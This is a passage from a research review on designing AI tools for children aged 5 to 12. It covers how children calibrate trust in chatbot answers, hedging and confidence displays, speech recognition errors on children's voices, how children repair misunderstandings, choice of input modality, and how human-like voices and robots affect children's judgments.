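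In AI Puzzlers, the children saw a picture, while the software turned each grid into rows of numbers before sending it to GPT-4o, so the contest was less even than it looked. Newer models also do much better on these puzzles. OpenAI's o3 model solved about three quarters of a held-out set of ARC puzzles in December 2024, before the AI Puzzlers paper came out, and the leading models of 2026 solve nearly all puzzles of this original kind. A child who plays the game with a current model would mostly see it succeed. A teacher could still run the lesson, because the game lets children choose older models, but should tell them that the model is old. Otherwise they may wrongly conclude that AI can't do puzzles, instead of learning that AI can be wrong while seeming sure.

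Grids also make errors unusually easy to see. Dangol and colleagues review earlier work by Solyst and others in which middle school pupils trusted ChatGPT's wrong answers because the text was neatly organised or the steps of a multiplication looked logical. The AI Puzzlers sessions had no comparison group and no later test with written answers, so we don't know whether children who laughed at a wrong grid would later question a wrong paragraph.

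In *Do You Trust It... or Check It?*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) used a task closer to ordinary questions. Twelve children aged 8 to 10 played a biology game in which they read a card of facts and made their own judgement. An AI then gave them a suggestion that was deliberately made partly wrong. They could accept it, question it or look for evidence among clues on the screen. In the 11 usable sessions, one child accepted the suggestion, three looked for evidence, five questioned it and two made no choice.

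These children doubted the AI much more than the work with middle school pupils would suggest, probably in large part because of the game's design. Each child had just read the relevant facts, and a button labelled for questioning the AI is a hint that the AI may need questioning. Of the five who questioned it, three pointed to a mistake in the idea, one cited evidence from the game and one simply disagreed. All four children who had a chatty, friendly version questioned it, while children with a plainer version more often looked for evidence. The groups were so small that this difference could easily be due to chance.

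Logs of everyday use could show what children do without such buttons. Harvard Learn Lab's *Science and Curiosity with AI* describes Curio the Catbot, a question-answering app that children use several times a week for two weeks. Oh, Zhang and Xu, whose 2025 work on children's questions to a chatbot is cited above, looked at how children followed up answers that they judged accurate or inaccurate. Follow-up questions are a promising but ambiguous measure, because a child might ask "Why?" after believing the answer and wanting to know more, or after not believing it. To tell which, researchers also have to ask the child whether the answer was accurate.

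### What children build when they want a chatbot to be trusted

In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026), 115 US pupils built chatbots with a tool called LUMI. The youngest were in second and third grade and used a version with speech. Two sliders, one for confidence and one for transparency, controlled how each chatbot talked. Each slider had three levels and started at 2. At low confidence the chatbot used phrases like "I'm not sure, but...", at medium it told the user to verify, and at high it said "The answer is...". At low transparency it gave answers without any context, and at high transparency it also gave its limits, its sources and any doubt unprompted.

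| Pupils | Chatbots | Average confidence (1–3) | Average transparency (1–3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary, grades 2–3 | 44 | 2.68 | 2.18 |
| Middle school, ages 10–13 | 58 | 2.62 | 2.28 |
| High school, ages 14–18 | 17 | 2.29 | 2.59 |

No elementary pupil chose low confidence, so an average of 2.68 means about 30 of the 44 chatbots were at the top setting. Younger children seem to think a trustworthy chatbot sounds sure of itself, while teenagers seem to think it admits its limits.

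The three groups differed in more than age, however. The elementary pupils made talking toys in a three-week summer programme at school, the middle schoolers went to a two-day camp, and the high schoolers took an online course. There was no control group, and only 15 pupils were in high school. Nobody interviewed the elementary pupils about their settings, and some may have thought confidence was a good quality for a toy because adults usually describe it to children as a good quality.

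The middle schoolers' interviews show that "trustworthy" can mean that a chatbot works as intended, even if its answers are wrong. Ten of their 34 hobby chatbots were supposed to give wrong or nonsensical answers. One pupil called both of their chatbots, including one built to be wrong, "pretty trustworthy, because they both do what they're meant to do pretty well". A survey that asked this pupil whether the chatbot was trustworthy would record a yes without the reason for it. *Do Children Trust AI, and Should They?*, which developed a questionnaire with 289 children, also found that trust scales written for adults suit children poorly.

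### How much trust is the right amount?

Calibrated trust means believing a source about as often as it is right. It also means accepting the source's right answers and doubting its wrong ones. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 90 of them right, to three children.

| Child | Right, accepted | Wrong, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 90 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
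| Chooses with some skill | 85 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Rejects ten at random | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 |

The third child believes the chatbot as often as it is right, 90 times in 100, and does worst of all. Matching the overall rate doesn't help unless the child doubts the answers that are wrong. Telling a child that "AI is wrong 10% of the time" may produce a result like the one in the third row.

The first child, who accepts every answer, makes 90 good decisions. The second, who chooses which answers to accept, makes 91, counting wrong answers rejected as well as right answers accepted. The second child ends up with four false beliefs instead of ten, but misses five true answers. If missing a true answer does 1 unit of harm and believing a false one does *k* units, then accepting everything does 10*k* units of harm and choosing does 5 + 4*k*. Choosing is therefore better whenever *k* is above 5/6, which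 includes cases where a false belief is about as harmful as a missed fact. The advantage is much larger when a false belief is dangerous, such as one about which berries are safe to eat.

Suppose the chatbot improves until 99 of its 100 answers are right, but the second child still rejects about one right answer in 18 and six wrong ones in 10. This child now rejects 5.5 right answers on average to avoid 0.6 of a wrong one. A false belief would have to be about nine times as bad as a missed fact for this doubt to do more good than harm. As models improve, general suspicion leads a child to reject more right answers for each wrong one avoided, so the child needs better clues about which answers to check.

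Measuring this requires knowing which answers a child accepted and which of those were right. A rating of overall trust can't distinguish the second child from the third. The children in Liu and colleagues' study averaged a middling 3.33 for trust and reliance on the AI, and 4.83 for awareness that it could make errors. By 8 to 10, children apparently find it easy to understand that a tool can make errors, at least after a game full of them, but harder to tell when it has made one.

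### Hedging, and saying "I don't know"

A hedge such as "I think" or "this might be wrong" helps only if it appears more often with wrong answers than with right ones. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, and hedges 20, including 7 of the wrong ones. Then 35% of the hedged answers are wrong, compared with under 4% of the rest, and a child who checks only the hedged answers finds most of the mistakes with less work. If the chatbot hedges every answer, the hedges don't help the child tell which answers are more likely to be wrong. Neither does a permanent line at the bottom of the screen saying that AI can make mistakes.

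Developers can estimate whether an answer is doubtful by asking the model the same question several times and checking whether the answers agree, or by looking at the probabilities the model assigned to the words it chose. Neither method is reliable. A model that has learned a common misconception will repeat it consistently.

Ozturk and colleagues cite research by Li and others in which learners adopted fewer wrong answers when a chatbot expressed uncertainty, but they don't give the learners' ages. LUMI offered hedged wording to pupils of about 7 and up, but the study didn't test whether the wording changed what they believed. The experiments on confident speakers suggest that even preschoolers notice how sure someone sounds, though those speakers were people, not AI. A 5-year-old who can tell "I know" from "I think" also may not hear much difference between "probably" and "possibly".

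If an AI tool hedges too often, children may start to ignore the hedges, as adults do with cookie notices. Or they may take every hedge seriously and decide that the tool is no good. They would then miss out on its many right answers, and might switch to a tool that sounds surer but is less accurate.

"I don't know" is the clearest hedge, and a 5-year-old understands it. It also avoids giving a wrong answer, so the child doesn't have to remember both a claim and its warning. But the tool will sometimes withhold an answer that it had right. Preschoolers also tend to turn away from people who say they don't know the names of ordinary things, so they may stop listening to a toy that gives up on easy questions. When the tool doesn't know, it should at least suggest a next step, such as a book or an adult who may know. None of the child studies here compared an AI that admits ignorance with one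 that guesses, though the experiment would be inexpensive.

### Showing confidence, sources and second opinions

LUMI's full version placed a bar from 0 to 100 beside each answer, showing how confident the model was. The bar was separate from the confidence slider, so pupils could notice when a chatbot sounded certain but its bar was low. To interpret the bar, a child has to understand percentages, which most schools teach towards the end of the 5-to-12 range, and remember that about one in five answers marked 80 will be wrong. The number also has to be accurate. Ozturk and colleagues didn't test the bar on its own, and the pupils who used this version were 10 or older.

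One proposal for younger children is a coloured signal that turns green when the chatbot's confidence matched its accuracy and red when it didn't. This could work in a lesson where the teacher already has the right answers. It can't work for a live question, because there would be no reason to show a child an answer the tool had already detected as wrong. A designer might instead show green for a high confidence score, but many 6-year-olds would read green as "correct".

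Naming a source gives the child something outside the tool to check, but a child may trust a source without opening it. In the research that Dangol and colleagues review, pupils trusted a list of scientific papers that an AI had made up, because the titles and dates looked plausible. Brookings' *Helping kids question what AI tells them* (2026) advises parents to treat it as a warning sign if a chatbot can't provide a real source that they can find. The advice is sound, but a child who is still learning to read needs an adult to check the source.

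The clue panel in Liu and colleagues' game is a better model for this age group. The panel put pictures and short texts next to the AI's suggestion, so checking took seconds. A toy could similarly come with a picture book and name the page to check. However, Liu and colleagues tested the panel only together with the game's other features, with children aged 8 to 10, and most of the children didn't cite the evidence when they explained their doubts.

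A second opinion is the option closest to the classic experiments, in which children compare two speakers. LUMI could have a separate model check an answer, or show two models' answers side by side. If the models disagree, at least one answer is wrong or incomplete. But they can also agree on a wrong answer, because models trained on much the same text share many mistakes. A 6-year-old who gets two fluent answers about volcanoes also has no good way to choose between them, and may pick the longer one or the one with the nicer voice. Again, nobody measured this feature's effect separately.

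One LUMI pupil, whose chatbot was making things up, added a rule that it must always double-check information before telling it to the user. The pupil said that this "helped a lot", and had seen the phrase about double-checking in the chatbot's displayed reasoning. But a model can produce the words "double check the information" without checking anything. A children's product should say "checked" only when the software has compared the answer with a source.

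### Practising on purpose

That pupil's rule may have seemed to help for another reason. When a separate model judged a pupil's instructions to be vague or inconsistent, LUMI secretly rewrote the chatbot's reply to be wrong but still fluent. It stopped doing this once the instructions no longer got a low rating, so a clearer set of rules could have ended the planted errors whether or not the pupil's rule itself did any good. Pupils may have learned that chatbots give wrong answers because of poor instructions, which is sometimes true, but a clear question can get a wrong answer too.

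Of these options, deliberate practice with errors has the most direct evidence from children of this age. Children aged 6 to 11 spotted and discussed mistakes in AI Puzzlers, as did children aged 8 to 10 in the biology game, and the experiments described in Scientific American suggest that noticing errors prompts children to start checking. In an interview for Children and Screens' *AI's Impact on Children's Social and Cognitive Development*, Xu, who ran the smart-speaker study with 3-to-6-year-olds, speculated that having to evaluate AI's misinformation could train critical thinking that children would also apply to people, but no one has shown this yet. The studies mostly record what children did while an adult or a game was prompting them to look for mistakes.

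The mix of right and wrong answers probably matters, because a game in which the AI is always wrong teaches children to reject every answer without judging it. Including correct answers that look odd would let a designer measure whether children reject those too. Children also need to know afterwards which answers were wrong, or some will come away with a false belief about biology. Liu and colleagues explained after the game that AI suggestions may need checking. LUMI's interface never showed that the error mode was on, which might be defensible in a supervised workshop but would be a bad idea in a product that children use alone.

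### One answer for two ages

A chatbot trained on older text could easily give a child an outdated answer with no sign of doubt. If a child asks how many moons Saturn has, for example, it might answer, "Saturn has 146 moons." That was the count in 2023, but in March 2025 astronomers announced 128 more, bringing the total to 274, and they may well find others.

Starting an answer about a planet's moons with "I might be wrong, but" would be an easy but inadequate way to show uncertainty. It would make the existence of the moons seem as doubtful as their number, and the child wouldn't learn why the answer might be wrong or what to do about it.

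The toy could tell a 6-year-old, "Saturn has more than 200 moons! People keep finding new ones." This answer doesn't need a hedge because "more than 200" will still be true after the next discovery. A child this age probably doesn't need the exact number, and the second sentence introduces the idea that facts in an answer can change. If the child asks for the exact number, the toy can suggest looking it up with a grown-up.

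For an 11-year-old, the written answer could be: "Astronomers had counted 274 moons by March 2025. They keep finding small ones, so this number may be out of date. NASA's page about Saturn's moons is a good place to check." This answer limits the doubt to one number, gives a reason and a date, and lets the child check it in a minute. The tool should mention the NASA page only if the developer has checked that it exists and gives a current count.

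## Should a child speak, type, tap or draw?

The two answers about Saturn's moons differ in channel as well as wording. A toy speaks the first, and the second appears on a screen. Designers call this channel the modality, and the main options are speech, text, pictures and touch, and physical objects. The child and the tool can use different modalities. A child can ask a question aloud and read the reply, or tap a picture of a dragon and hear a story about it.

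Speech is the obvious choice for children who can't read yet. Lovato, Piper and Wartella studied voice assistants for two weeks in the homes of 18 families with 5- and 6-year-olds, and suggested that the assistants could let children who can't read yet search the internet on their own. This depends on the software recognizing the child's words correctly.

### Why recognisers do worse on children's voices

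Developers train speech recognisers mostly on transcribed recordings of adults. A child's vocal tract is shorter than an adult's, which raises the frequencies that distinguish vowels. The Learning Agency's *Closing the Child Speech Recognition Gap* adds that children's pitch and speed vary more, and that they pronounce words less distinctly and often speak in noisier places. Children also stop, restart and mispronounce words, such as saying "pasketti" for "spaghetti".

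These causes are hard to separate because most of them change with age. *Causal Analysis of ASR Errors for Children* (Singh, Sahidullah and Kinnunen, 2025) maps which factors should affect which, then estimates the strength of each link from two collections of American children's speech. Age and the number of words in a recording mattered most, followed by background noise and pronunciation. Extra training on children's speech made the software less sensitive to age and pronunciation, but the number of words mattered as much as before.

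Researchers usually measure accuracy with the word error rate:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

A substitution is a wrong word in place of the right one, a deletion is a missing word, and an insertion is a word the child never said. Suppose a child asks, "Can a shark sleep while it is swimming?" and the software produces "Can a shark leap while it swimming now". The software has substituted "leap" for "sleep", deleted "is" and inserted "now". It made three errors and the child spoke eight words, so the word error rate is 3/8, or 37.5%.

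Only "leap" changes the question's meaning. With that error alone, the error rate would be 12.5% and the child would get an answer about jumping sharks. With only the other two errors, the rate would be 25%, but a language model would probably still answer correctly. The rate is useful for comparing speech recognisers, but it doesn't show how many questions change meaning.

Word error rate can also exceed 100%. In *Meet the winners of the On Top of Pasketti*, a write-up of a 2026 contest to build better speech recognisers for children, Flasterstein, Daley and Moshontz give the example of a child who said "firetruck". The software transcribed this as "why do not you wear", which is one substitution and four insertions for a single spoken word, or 500%. A one-word answer gives the software no surrounding words to guess from, and many questions that toys ask young children invite one-word answers.

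### Error rates in 2025 and 2026

On the contest's recordings of children, leading general-purpose speech recognisers had error rates of 40 to 80%, compared with under 10% for the best systems on adult speech. The winning entries more than halved the errors on children's speech. The organisers then retrained the winning approach on more data, and DrivenData's *On Top of Pasketti* breaks down the new model's results by age.

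Other recent papers tested speech recognisers on different groups of children. *KIRA* (2026), which describes a reading-screening system, compared seven recognisers on recordings of pupils talking with a science tutor. *Evaluating Automatic Speech Recognition Pipelines for Mandarin-English Bilingual Child Language Assessment* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2025) used recordings of 53 online sessions. *Arabic Little STT* (2025) tested eight versions of Whisper, OpenAI's widely used recogniser, on Arabic-speaking children.

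| Children | Recogniser | Word error rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, ages 5–7, 8–11, 12 and over | Open model trained on children's speech | 11%, 10%, 5% | DrivenData |
| US, reading aloud, kindergarten and grades 1, 3, 5 | Small Whisper model | 85%, 38%, 23%, 19% | Singh and colleagues |
| English, grades 3–5, discussing science | Seven general recognisers | 14% to 38% | *KIRA* |
| The same pupils' recordings | Best recogniser after training on children | 9% | *KIRA* |
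| Mandarin-English bilingual | Whisper with extra processing | 35%, or 30% on speech mixing the languages | Wu and colleagues |
| Arabic-speaking | Best of eight Whisper versions | 66% | *Arabic Little STT* |

The recordings differ too much to compare rows directly. Within rows, training on children's speech greatly improves recognition, and kindergartners' speech is much harder to recognise than first graders'. For kindergartners, words the children never said account for 47 of the 85 percentage points of error. A toy with a recogniser like this could respond at length to something a 5-year-old didn't say.

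Noise can undo much of the recent progress in speech recognition. The contest's winning word-recognition model had an error rate of about 19% on the general test but 48% on noisy classroom recordings. A company that quoted the 19% figure for a classroom product would mislead buyers.

There is less evidence on accent than on age. The Learning Agency reports higher error rates for adults who speak African American English or Southern US English, and preliminary findings of an even larger gap among children. *Evaluating Speech to Text for Children with Speech Impairment* found that all the models it tested made substantial errors with conditions such as stuttering and dysarthria, in which weak muscle control makes speech unclear. A tool that accepts only speech is barely usable for some of these children, even if its average accuracy is excellent.

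### How errors add up

Suppose the software misunderstands one turn in ten badly enough to give the wrong reply. If these errors are independent, a ten-turn conversation has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of having no wrong replies. That chance rises to about 60% if the error rate is one turn in twenty, and 90% if it is one in a hundred. A tool that works well for single questions can therefore work poorly for telling a long story.

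In practice, errors aren't independent. The system will often mishear a child who has a lisp or is talking in a kitchen with the tap running, but almost never mishear another child. More than 35% of conversations will therefore have no errors, but the same children will experience most of the failures. Designers who look only at the average may not notice that a few children can hardly use the product.

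### What children do when it mishears them

A misunderstanding in conversation is called a breakdown, and an attempt to fix it is called a repair. In *I Said Knight, Not Night!*, Li, Thomas and colleagues (2024) had 71 children aged 4 to 8 make up stories for about 20 minutes with either a person or a smart speaker running OpenAI's GPT-4.

Children had 105 communication breakdowns with the AI and 74 with the person, so people often misunderstand young children too. Unclear or misheard speech caused about two thirds of the breakdowns with the AI and under half of those with the person. Older children had fewer breakdowns.

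The children's responses differed much more. The counts below come from the paper's percentages, and the last row assumes one response per breakdown.

| Child's response | With the AI | With the person |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the words | 4 | 30 |
| Corrected the partner | 8 | 14 |
| Asked for clarification | 24 | 14 |
| Went along with the mistake | 9 | 0 |
| Did none of these | 60 | 16 |

In one conversation, a child said "perhaps" and the AI mistook it for "a hat", said that sounded fun and asked what colour the hat was. The child smiled awkwardly and said, "Yellow." Children went along with the AI's mistake like this in only about nine cases. Much more often, they didn't try to fix the breakdown and let it pass.

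The children may have expected a correction to be useless, or they may not have cared, since a yellow hat fits easily into a story. A child asking for help with a sum has more reason to object, but the study doesn't show whether they would. Children who tended to attribute minds to animals, machines and plants made more attempts to clear up misunderstandings with both partners, and this link did not differ reliably between the two.

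Gampe and colleagues (2023) staged misunderstandings in a treasure-hunt game that children aged 5 and 6 played with a partner introduced as either a person or a voice assistant. After a misunderstanding, children who thought they were talking to a voice assistant were less forgiving and less likely to stay engaged than those who thought they were talking to a person.

Gampe and Zahner-Ritter (2021), in *Differences between human- and robot- directed speech and communication*, report early results from half of the 50 children in their sample. Children who believed their partner, Sila, was a robot did less to establish mutual understanding than those who believed Sila was human. When Sila misunderstood them, they also tended to say less and to speak more slowly and at a lower pitch.

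Older children seem to make more vocal effort when they talk to a device. In *Children and adults produce distinct technology- and human-directed speech* (Cohn, Barreda and colleagues, 2024), 49 children aged 7 to 12 and 68 adults read short sentences to Alexa and to a person over Zoom. Alexa played a fixed script, and both Alexa and the person were set up to seem unsure of 4 of the 24 words, for example by saying they had heard "pick or pig". Both age groups spoke at a higher pitch to Alexa and took longer to say the sentences. Children raised their pitch more than adults did, and raised it further after Alexa seemed to mishear them.

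Cohn and colleagues interpret this as a strategy children learn from being misunderstood. It isn't clear that the strategy works, because the pitch changes were well under a semitone and a higher voice is even less like the adult voices most speech recognisers were trained on. The younger German children's lower pitch could come from their age, their language, or playing a game instead of reading sentences off a list.

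Cohn and colleagues also describe an earlier museum study in Sweden, where children aged 9 to 12 tended to repeat themselves more loudly and clearly after an error, while adults tended to rephrase. Rephrasing probably helps more when a recogniser keeps failing on one word, because it may avoid that word. A tool could prompt children to rephrase by asking, "Can you say it a different way?"

### Text

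Most children this age type slowly. If a 7-year-old types six words a minute, a nine-word question that takes a few seconds to say takes a minute and a half to type. A slow typist may also shorten the question and leave out necessary detail. The museum studies by Kosoy and colleagues don't show whether children could have used ChatGPT alone, because an adult did the typing.

Typing mistakes are easier to handle than speech recognition errors. Most language models can interpret "do fish sleap" when a child types it. A speech recogniser usually produces correctly spelled words, so if a child says "do fish sleep" and it produces "do fish leap", the result looks fine on the screen. A beginning reader may not notice the error, and the language model will respond to the wrong question.

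The answer also has to be readable. Developers can ask the model for short sentences and common words. Figueiredo (2025) found in *Designing Smarter Conversational Agents for Kids* that structured instructions improved readability in 1,200 simulated exchanges with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, but no children read those answers. Readability formulas mostly measure word and sentence length, so they can rate "The sun is hot plasma" as easy even though a child may not know the word "plasma".

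The main advantage of text is that it stays visible. A child can reread a difficult sentence, compare two answers, or show a teacher the exact words. A 6-year-old who gets lost halfway through a spoken answer has to ask for it again. Text also makes it easier to see what the system received, which a speaker without a screen doesn't display.

Figueiredo reports, based on a review of earlier research, that smart speakers encourage short exchanges about jokes and music, while phones, tablets and computers support longer work towards a goal. The difference may partly come from why people use each device. A family that buys a speaker to play music will probably use it mostly for music, even if it could also help with homework.

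### Pictures, touch and objects

Tapping a picture requires neither spelling nor clear speech, and the software almost always registers the right choice. But the child has to understand the picture and find what they want among options somebody else chose. Tapping therefore works well for choosing a dragon or a whale, but less well for asking why dragons aren't real.

Drawing gives the child more freedom, especially when they can picture something but don't know its name. Many models accept images, but the software may mistake a child's drawing of a horse for a dog. The child can't discover this by looking at the drawing again, because to them it's clearly a horse. The tool should therefore name what it has recognized and let the child correct any mistake before it makes a picture or story.

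Pictures also help when the tool replies, because even a child who can't read may spot a mistake in one, as in AI Puzzlers. If the tool showed a leaping fish next to the answer "Yes, salmon do!", a 5-year-old might notice that it had answered a different question.

Children can also make a request by arranging physical objects that each stand for part of it. *Child-Friendly Human-AI Interaction* (Süner-Pla-Cerdà, Şahin and Kumbasar, 2025) describes a six-week project in which 36 industrial design students in Ankara created tools of this kind for children of about 4 to 6. The students divided each kind of content into parts and gave each part its own token. To make a song, for example, a child might place tokens for instruments and themes on a wheel like a record player. In a storytelling design called Robodamus Tales, children combine a face, a body and legs to set a character's feeling,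 job and personality, then use a wand to start the story.

Tokens stay on the table, so the child can see the request and change one part at a time. They also limit what the child can ask for. A set with eight characters, eight places and eight themes allows 512 combinations, but the child can't use it to ask for something about their own hamster. The software also adds instructions the child can't see, so the tokens show only the child's part of the request.

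No child used any of these designs. The students built models that looked realistic but didn't work, and made sample songs and stories with existing AI tools. Süner-Pla-Cerdà and colleagues note that evidence for the benefits of physical interfaces is limited. The project offers useful ideas for 5- and 6-year-olds but has very few for older children. A 10-year-old who can type "a sad pirate who is afraid of fish" would probably find a box of tokens restrictive, though objects could still suit group work or children who find typing difficult.

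### Making misunderstandings cheap to fix

A child needs to know when the microphone is on. A light or short sound can show when the tool starts listening, and a different one can show that it is preparing its answer. Without these signals, a child may start speaking too early and not know that the answer was wrong because the tool missed the first words. Other people in the room can also tell from the signal that the device may be recording them.

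The tool then has to give the child time to finish. Young children often pause in the middle of a sentence, and Figueiredo cites several studies in which voice agents mistook these pauses for the end of a turn and replied too soon. If a toy waits 0.8 seconds and a child pauses for 1.5 seconds after "Can a shark", the toy will answer half a question. Waiting three seconds after every turn would avoid this but slow down every conversation. A button that the child holds while talking marks the end of the turn clearly, provided the child remembers to keep holding it.

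A tool with a screen should show the words it recognised. A smart speaker can repeat them in its answer, as in "You asked if fish leap." The Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Alexa, Let's Work on Your Communication Skills* points out that a vague reply such as "I'm not sure" doesn't show families what went wrong, while acting on the misheard words at least shows them where the problem was.

Repeating the words back may not be enough, though. The child who said "perhaps" heard the AI say "a hat" but went along with it. Correcting the AI would have meant interrupting the story and explaining the mistake. A large "not that" button would let a child reject the hat without explaining anything. The tool could then offer two pictures to choose from or ask for different words. After a second failure, it should suggest another way to answer instead of asking for the same sentence again.

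By a rough calculation, getting children to correct an AI as readily as they correct a person could help about as much as halving the number of turns the software mishears. In the study by Li and colleagues, children tried to repair about 34% of breakdowns with the AI, leaving out the cases where they went along with it, and 78% with the person. If the software mishears one turn in ten and each attempted repair works four times in five, ten turns in a row all end up right about 47% of the time at the lower repair rate and 68% at the higher one. Halving the number of misheard turns while children still repair at the lower rate would give 69%.

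Asking "Did you say fish?" after every turn would catch more errors, but if the tool mishears one turn in ten, the child would answer nine unnecessary questions for each useful one. Tools should ask for confirmation only before actions that are hard to undo or would waste a lot of time if the tool misheard the request, such as sending a message, deleting a drawing or starting a 20-minute story. The child should be able to confirm by tapping, since a spoken "yes" can also be misheard.

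### Choosing by reading ability as well as age

Speech lets children who can't read use the tool, but a speaking tool has more human cues than a text one, which may affect how much of a mind children think it has. Most of these cues come from the tool's voice rather than the child's, so a child who can read could ask aloud and get a written answer. This would avoid slow typing and many of the human cues. A child who can't read needs spoken answers for anything pictures can't explain, and for those answers the designer can only choose what kind of voice to use.

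Reading ability is a better guide than age to which modality should come first.

| Reading and typing | Often at ages | Child asks by | Tool answers with | Child fixes a mistake by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can't yet read sentences | 5–6 | Speech, picture buttons or objects | Short speech and pictures | Tapping "not that" or another picture |
| Reads short sentences, types slowly | 7–8 | Speech, with typing available | Short text, read aloud on request | Tapping the wrong word and saying it again |
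| Reads fluently, types fairly well | 9–12 | Typing, with speech available | Text, with pictures where useful | Editing the question |

No study has compared these combinations with children at each reading level, so the table is a starting point. The case for the first row is the strongest, because a non-reader can't use a text-only tool. The middle row is the least certain, because children of 7 or 8 might read the transcript and catch errors, or they might ignore it once they hear an answer.

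Age still matters for the tool's subject matter, tone and look. An 11-year-old with dyslexia may need speech input and read-aloud text, but probably doesn't want a cartoon character that talks in very short sentences. A 6-year-old who reads fluently can use text, but still needs answers suited to their age. A child who is new to English may read it better than they pronounce it, or the reverse.

The tool can't tell from a child's date of birth whether speaking, typing, tapping or drawing will suit them best. A parent or teacher can choose a starting point, and the child should be able to switch at any time with a microphone, keyboard or picture button that is always in the same place. The tool shouldn't treat switching as a failure. A child who reads well may still want to talk while building with blocks, and one who usually talks may need to type when a younger brother is asleep nearby.

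## How human-like should the tool look and sound?

A child who can't read needs spoken answers, so designers have to choose a voice. Voice is one of several features that can make a tool seem like a person. Others include a face or body, a name and gender, use of the word "I", the speed of replies, and movement. Designers can change each feature separately, although they tend to choose them as a set. For example, a toy bear called Bruno may seem to need a gruff voice, but he could keep his name and fur and speak in a voice that is clearly not human.

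Adding human-like features to a machine doesn't always make children think it has more of a mind. The children Flanagan and colleagues interviewed thought a motionless Alexa speaker had more of a mind than a moving Roomba, and nearly as much as the humanoid robot Nao. Talking may influence children's judgments more than moving or having limbs, but the three machines differed in too many ways to be sure. To learn what one feature does, researchers have to change only that feature.

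### A person hidden behind a speaker

In *What makes children perceive or not perceive minds in generative AI?*, Xu, Thomas and colleagues (2025) had 119 children aged 4 to 8 make up stories with one of three partners: a generative AI heard through a speaker, a person in the room, or an unseen person heard through a speaker.

If the study had compared only the AI and the visible person, any difference in children's reactions could have come from how the AI talked or from its lack of a body. The hidden person helps separate these explanations. The AI and the hidden person both reached the child as a voice from a speaker, so a difference in reactions to them points to speech, including word choice, tone and pauses. A difference in reactions to the hidden and visible person points to physical presence, since both talked like people.

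Children clearly distinguished a person they could see from the AI, both in how they communicated and in how they perceived their partner. They also perceived a person they could only hear differently from the AI, but the differences were subtler. When children could only hear their partner, they judged how human it was by its words and manner of speaking. Appearance mattered more when they could see their partner.

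"Appearance" here includes how a person in the room smiles, nods and watches the child, as well as how they look. The experiment doesn't show which of these mattered, or whether a furry body or a cartoon face would have a similar effect. But it suggests that designers worried about children mistaking a tool for a person should think about its body at least as carefully as its voice.

Xu told Children and Screens that children struggled to distinguish AI replies from human ones unless the researchers told them in advance. They often relied on small talk, such as "How are you?" or thanks for a question, but this is a poor clue because a developer can add it with one line in the system prompt.

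### What a lively voice adds

In *Flat vs. Expressive Storytelling*, Kory Westlund, Jeong and colleagues (2017) had a furry robot called Tega tell a picture-book story to 45 children aged 4 to 7, with an average age of about 5. An actress recorded the robot's lines in two versions, one full of emotion and one flat, like an old speech synthesiser. The children then retold the story to a puppet that had supposedly slept through it. Some retold it again four to six weeks later, and 29 children gave usable retellings both times.

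| Average result | Expressive voice | Flat voice |
|---|---|---|
| Test words identified, out of 6 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Robot's phrases reused in first retelling | 6.7 | 4.5 |
| Length of first retelling, in words | 192 | 211 |
| Length of retelling weeks later, in words | 169 | 125 |

The differences in test words and in the length of the first retelling could easily be due to chance. Children also said they liked the robot about equally with either voice. The clearest benefit came weeks later, when children who had heard the expressive voice told longer stories. The flat-voice group had more native English speakers, which should have helped it, so language ability probably doesn't explain the result. But the groups were small, and the researchers measured many outcomes, some of which showed no benefit.

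The experiment supports using a lively voice rather than a dull one. Both voices were human, so it did not test whether a lively synthetic voice would work as well.

In customer-service calls, the voice that sounds more human isn't always the one people would rather talk to. Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls*, had listeners compare synthetic voices with actors speaking the same lines. Listeners judged the synthetic voice more human in 19% of comparisons, but would rather have talked to it in 36%, and in 49% for the best-liked system. Children may want something different from a storyteller, but the result weakens the assumption that people only enjoy voices that pass for human.

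Hanulíková, Tolksdorf and Kapp (2026), in *Robot speech*, recommend voices for children's robots that are expressive but openly artificial. They distinguish the sound of a voice, such as its pitch and timbre, from its delivery, such as its speed and rhythm. Bruno could have a slightly metallic timbre and still slow down before the scary part of a story. The proposal is attractive because it would keep the benefit that Kory Westlund and colleagues found while constantly reminding the child that the speaker is a machine. Nobody seems to have compared such a voice directly with a human-sounding one in a long-term study of children, and Hanulíková and colleagues call for experiments.

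Some evidence counts against giving the tool a recognisably artificial voice. *Neural mechanisms of video learning influenced by pedagogical agents' image and voice* summarises research on the "voice effect", in which people learn better from human narration than from machine narration. One explanation is that human voices have richer intonation and a more natural rhythm. If so, an expressive synthetic voice might close much of the gap without hiding that it is artificial.

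### Robots that think and robots that feel

Children's ideas about a machine also depend on what adults say about it. Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025), in *The Minds That Matter*, showed children aged 6 to 9 pictures of four Nao robots that differed only in colour. An experimenter said one robot could think, remember and make choices. Another could feel happy, sad or loving, and knew what was nice and mean. A third could feel hunger, pain and tiredness, and the last could do none of these things. The children then rated each robot from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("a lot").

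These averages come from the second of three experiments, with 96 children. In this version, the experimenter also said what each robot couldn't do and checked that the child had understood.

| Robot's description | Nice | Smart | Want to be friends | Want to learn from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks | 1.94 | 2.28 | 2.03 | 2.02 |
| Feels emotions | 2.45 | 1.51 | 1.98 | 1.62 |
| Has bodily feelings | 2.02 | 1.34 | 1.75 | 1.51 |
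| None of these | 1.56 | 0.79 | 1.27 | 0.99 |

Children thought the feeling robot was the nicest and the thinking robot the smartest. They were about equally keen to befriend both, but preferred to learn from the thinking robot. Cohen's *d* measures the size of such gaps by dividing the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The feeling robot led the thinking robot by 0.45 in niceness. The thinking robot led by 0.61 in smartness and by 0.33 in how much children wanted to learn from it. Most of these distinctions became reliable at around age 7 or 8.

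In another experiment, with 96 other children, half heard the thinking robot and the feeling robot give different names for an unfamiliar object. From the age of about seven and a half, children tended to accept the name the thinking robot gave. The other half chose which robot's example to follow when giving things such as stickers to children who had none. They showed no preference for either robot.

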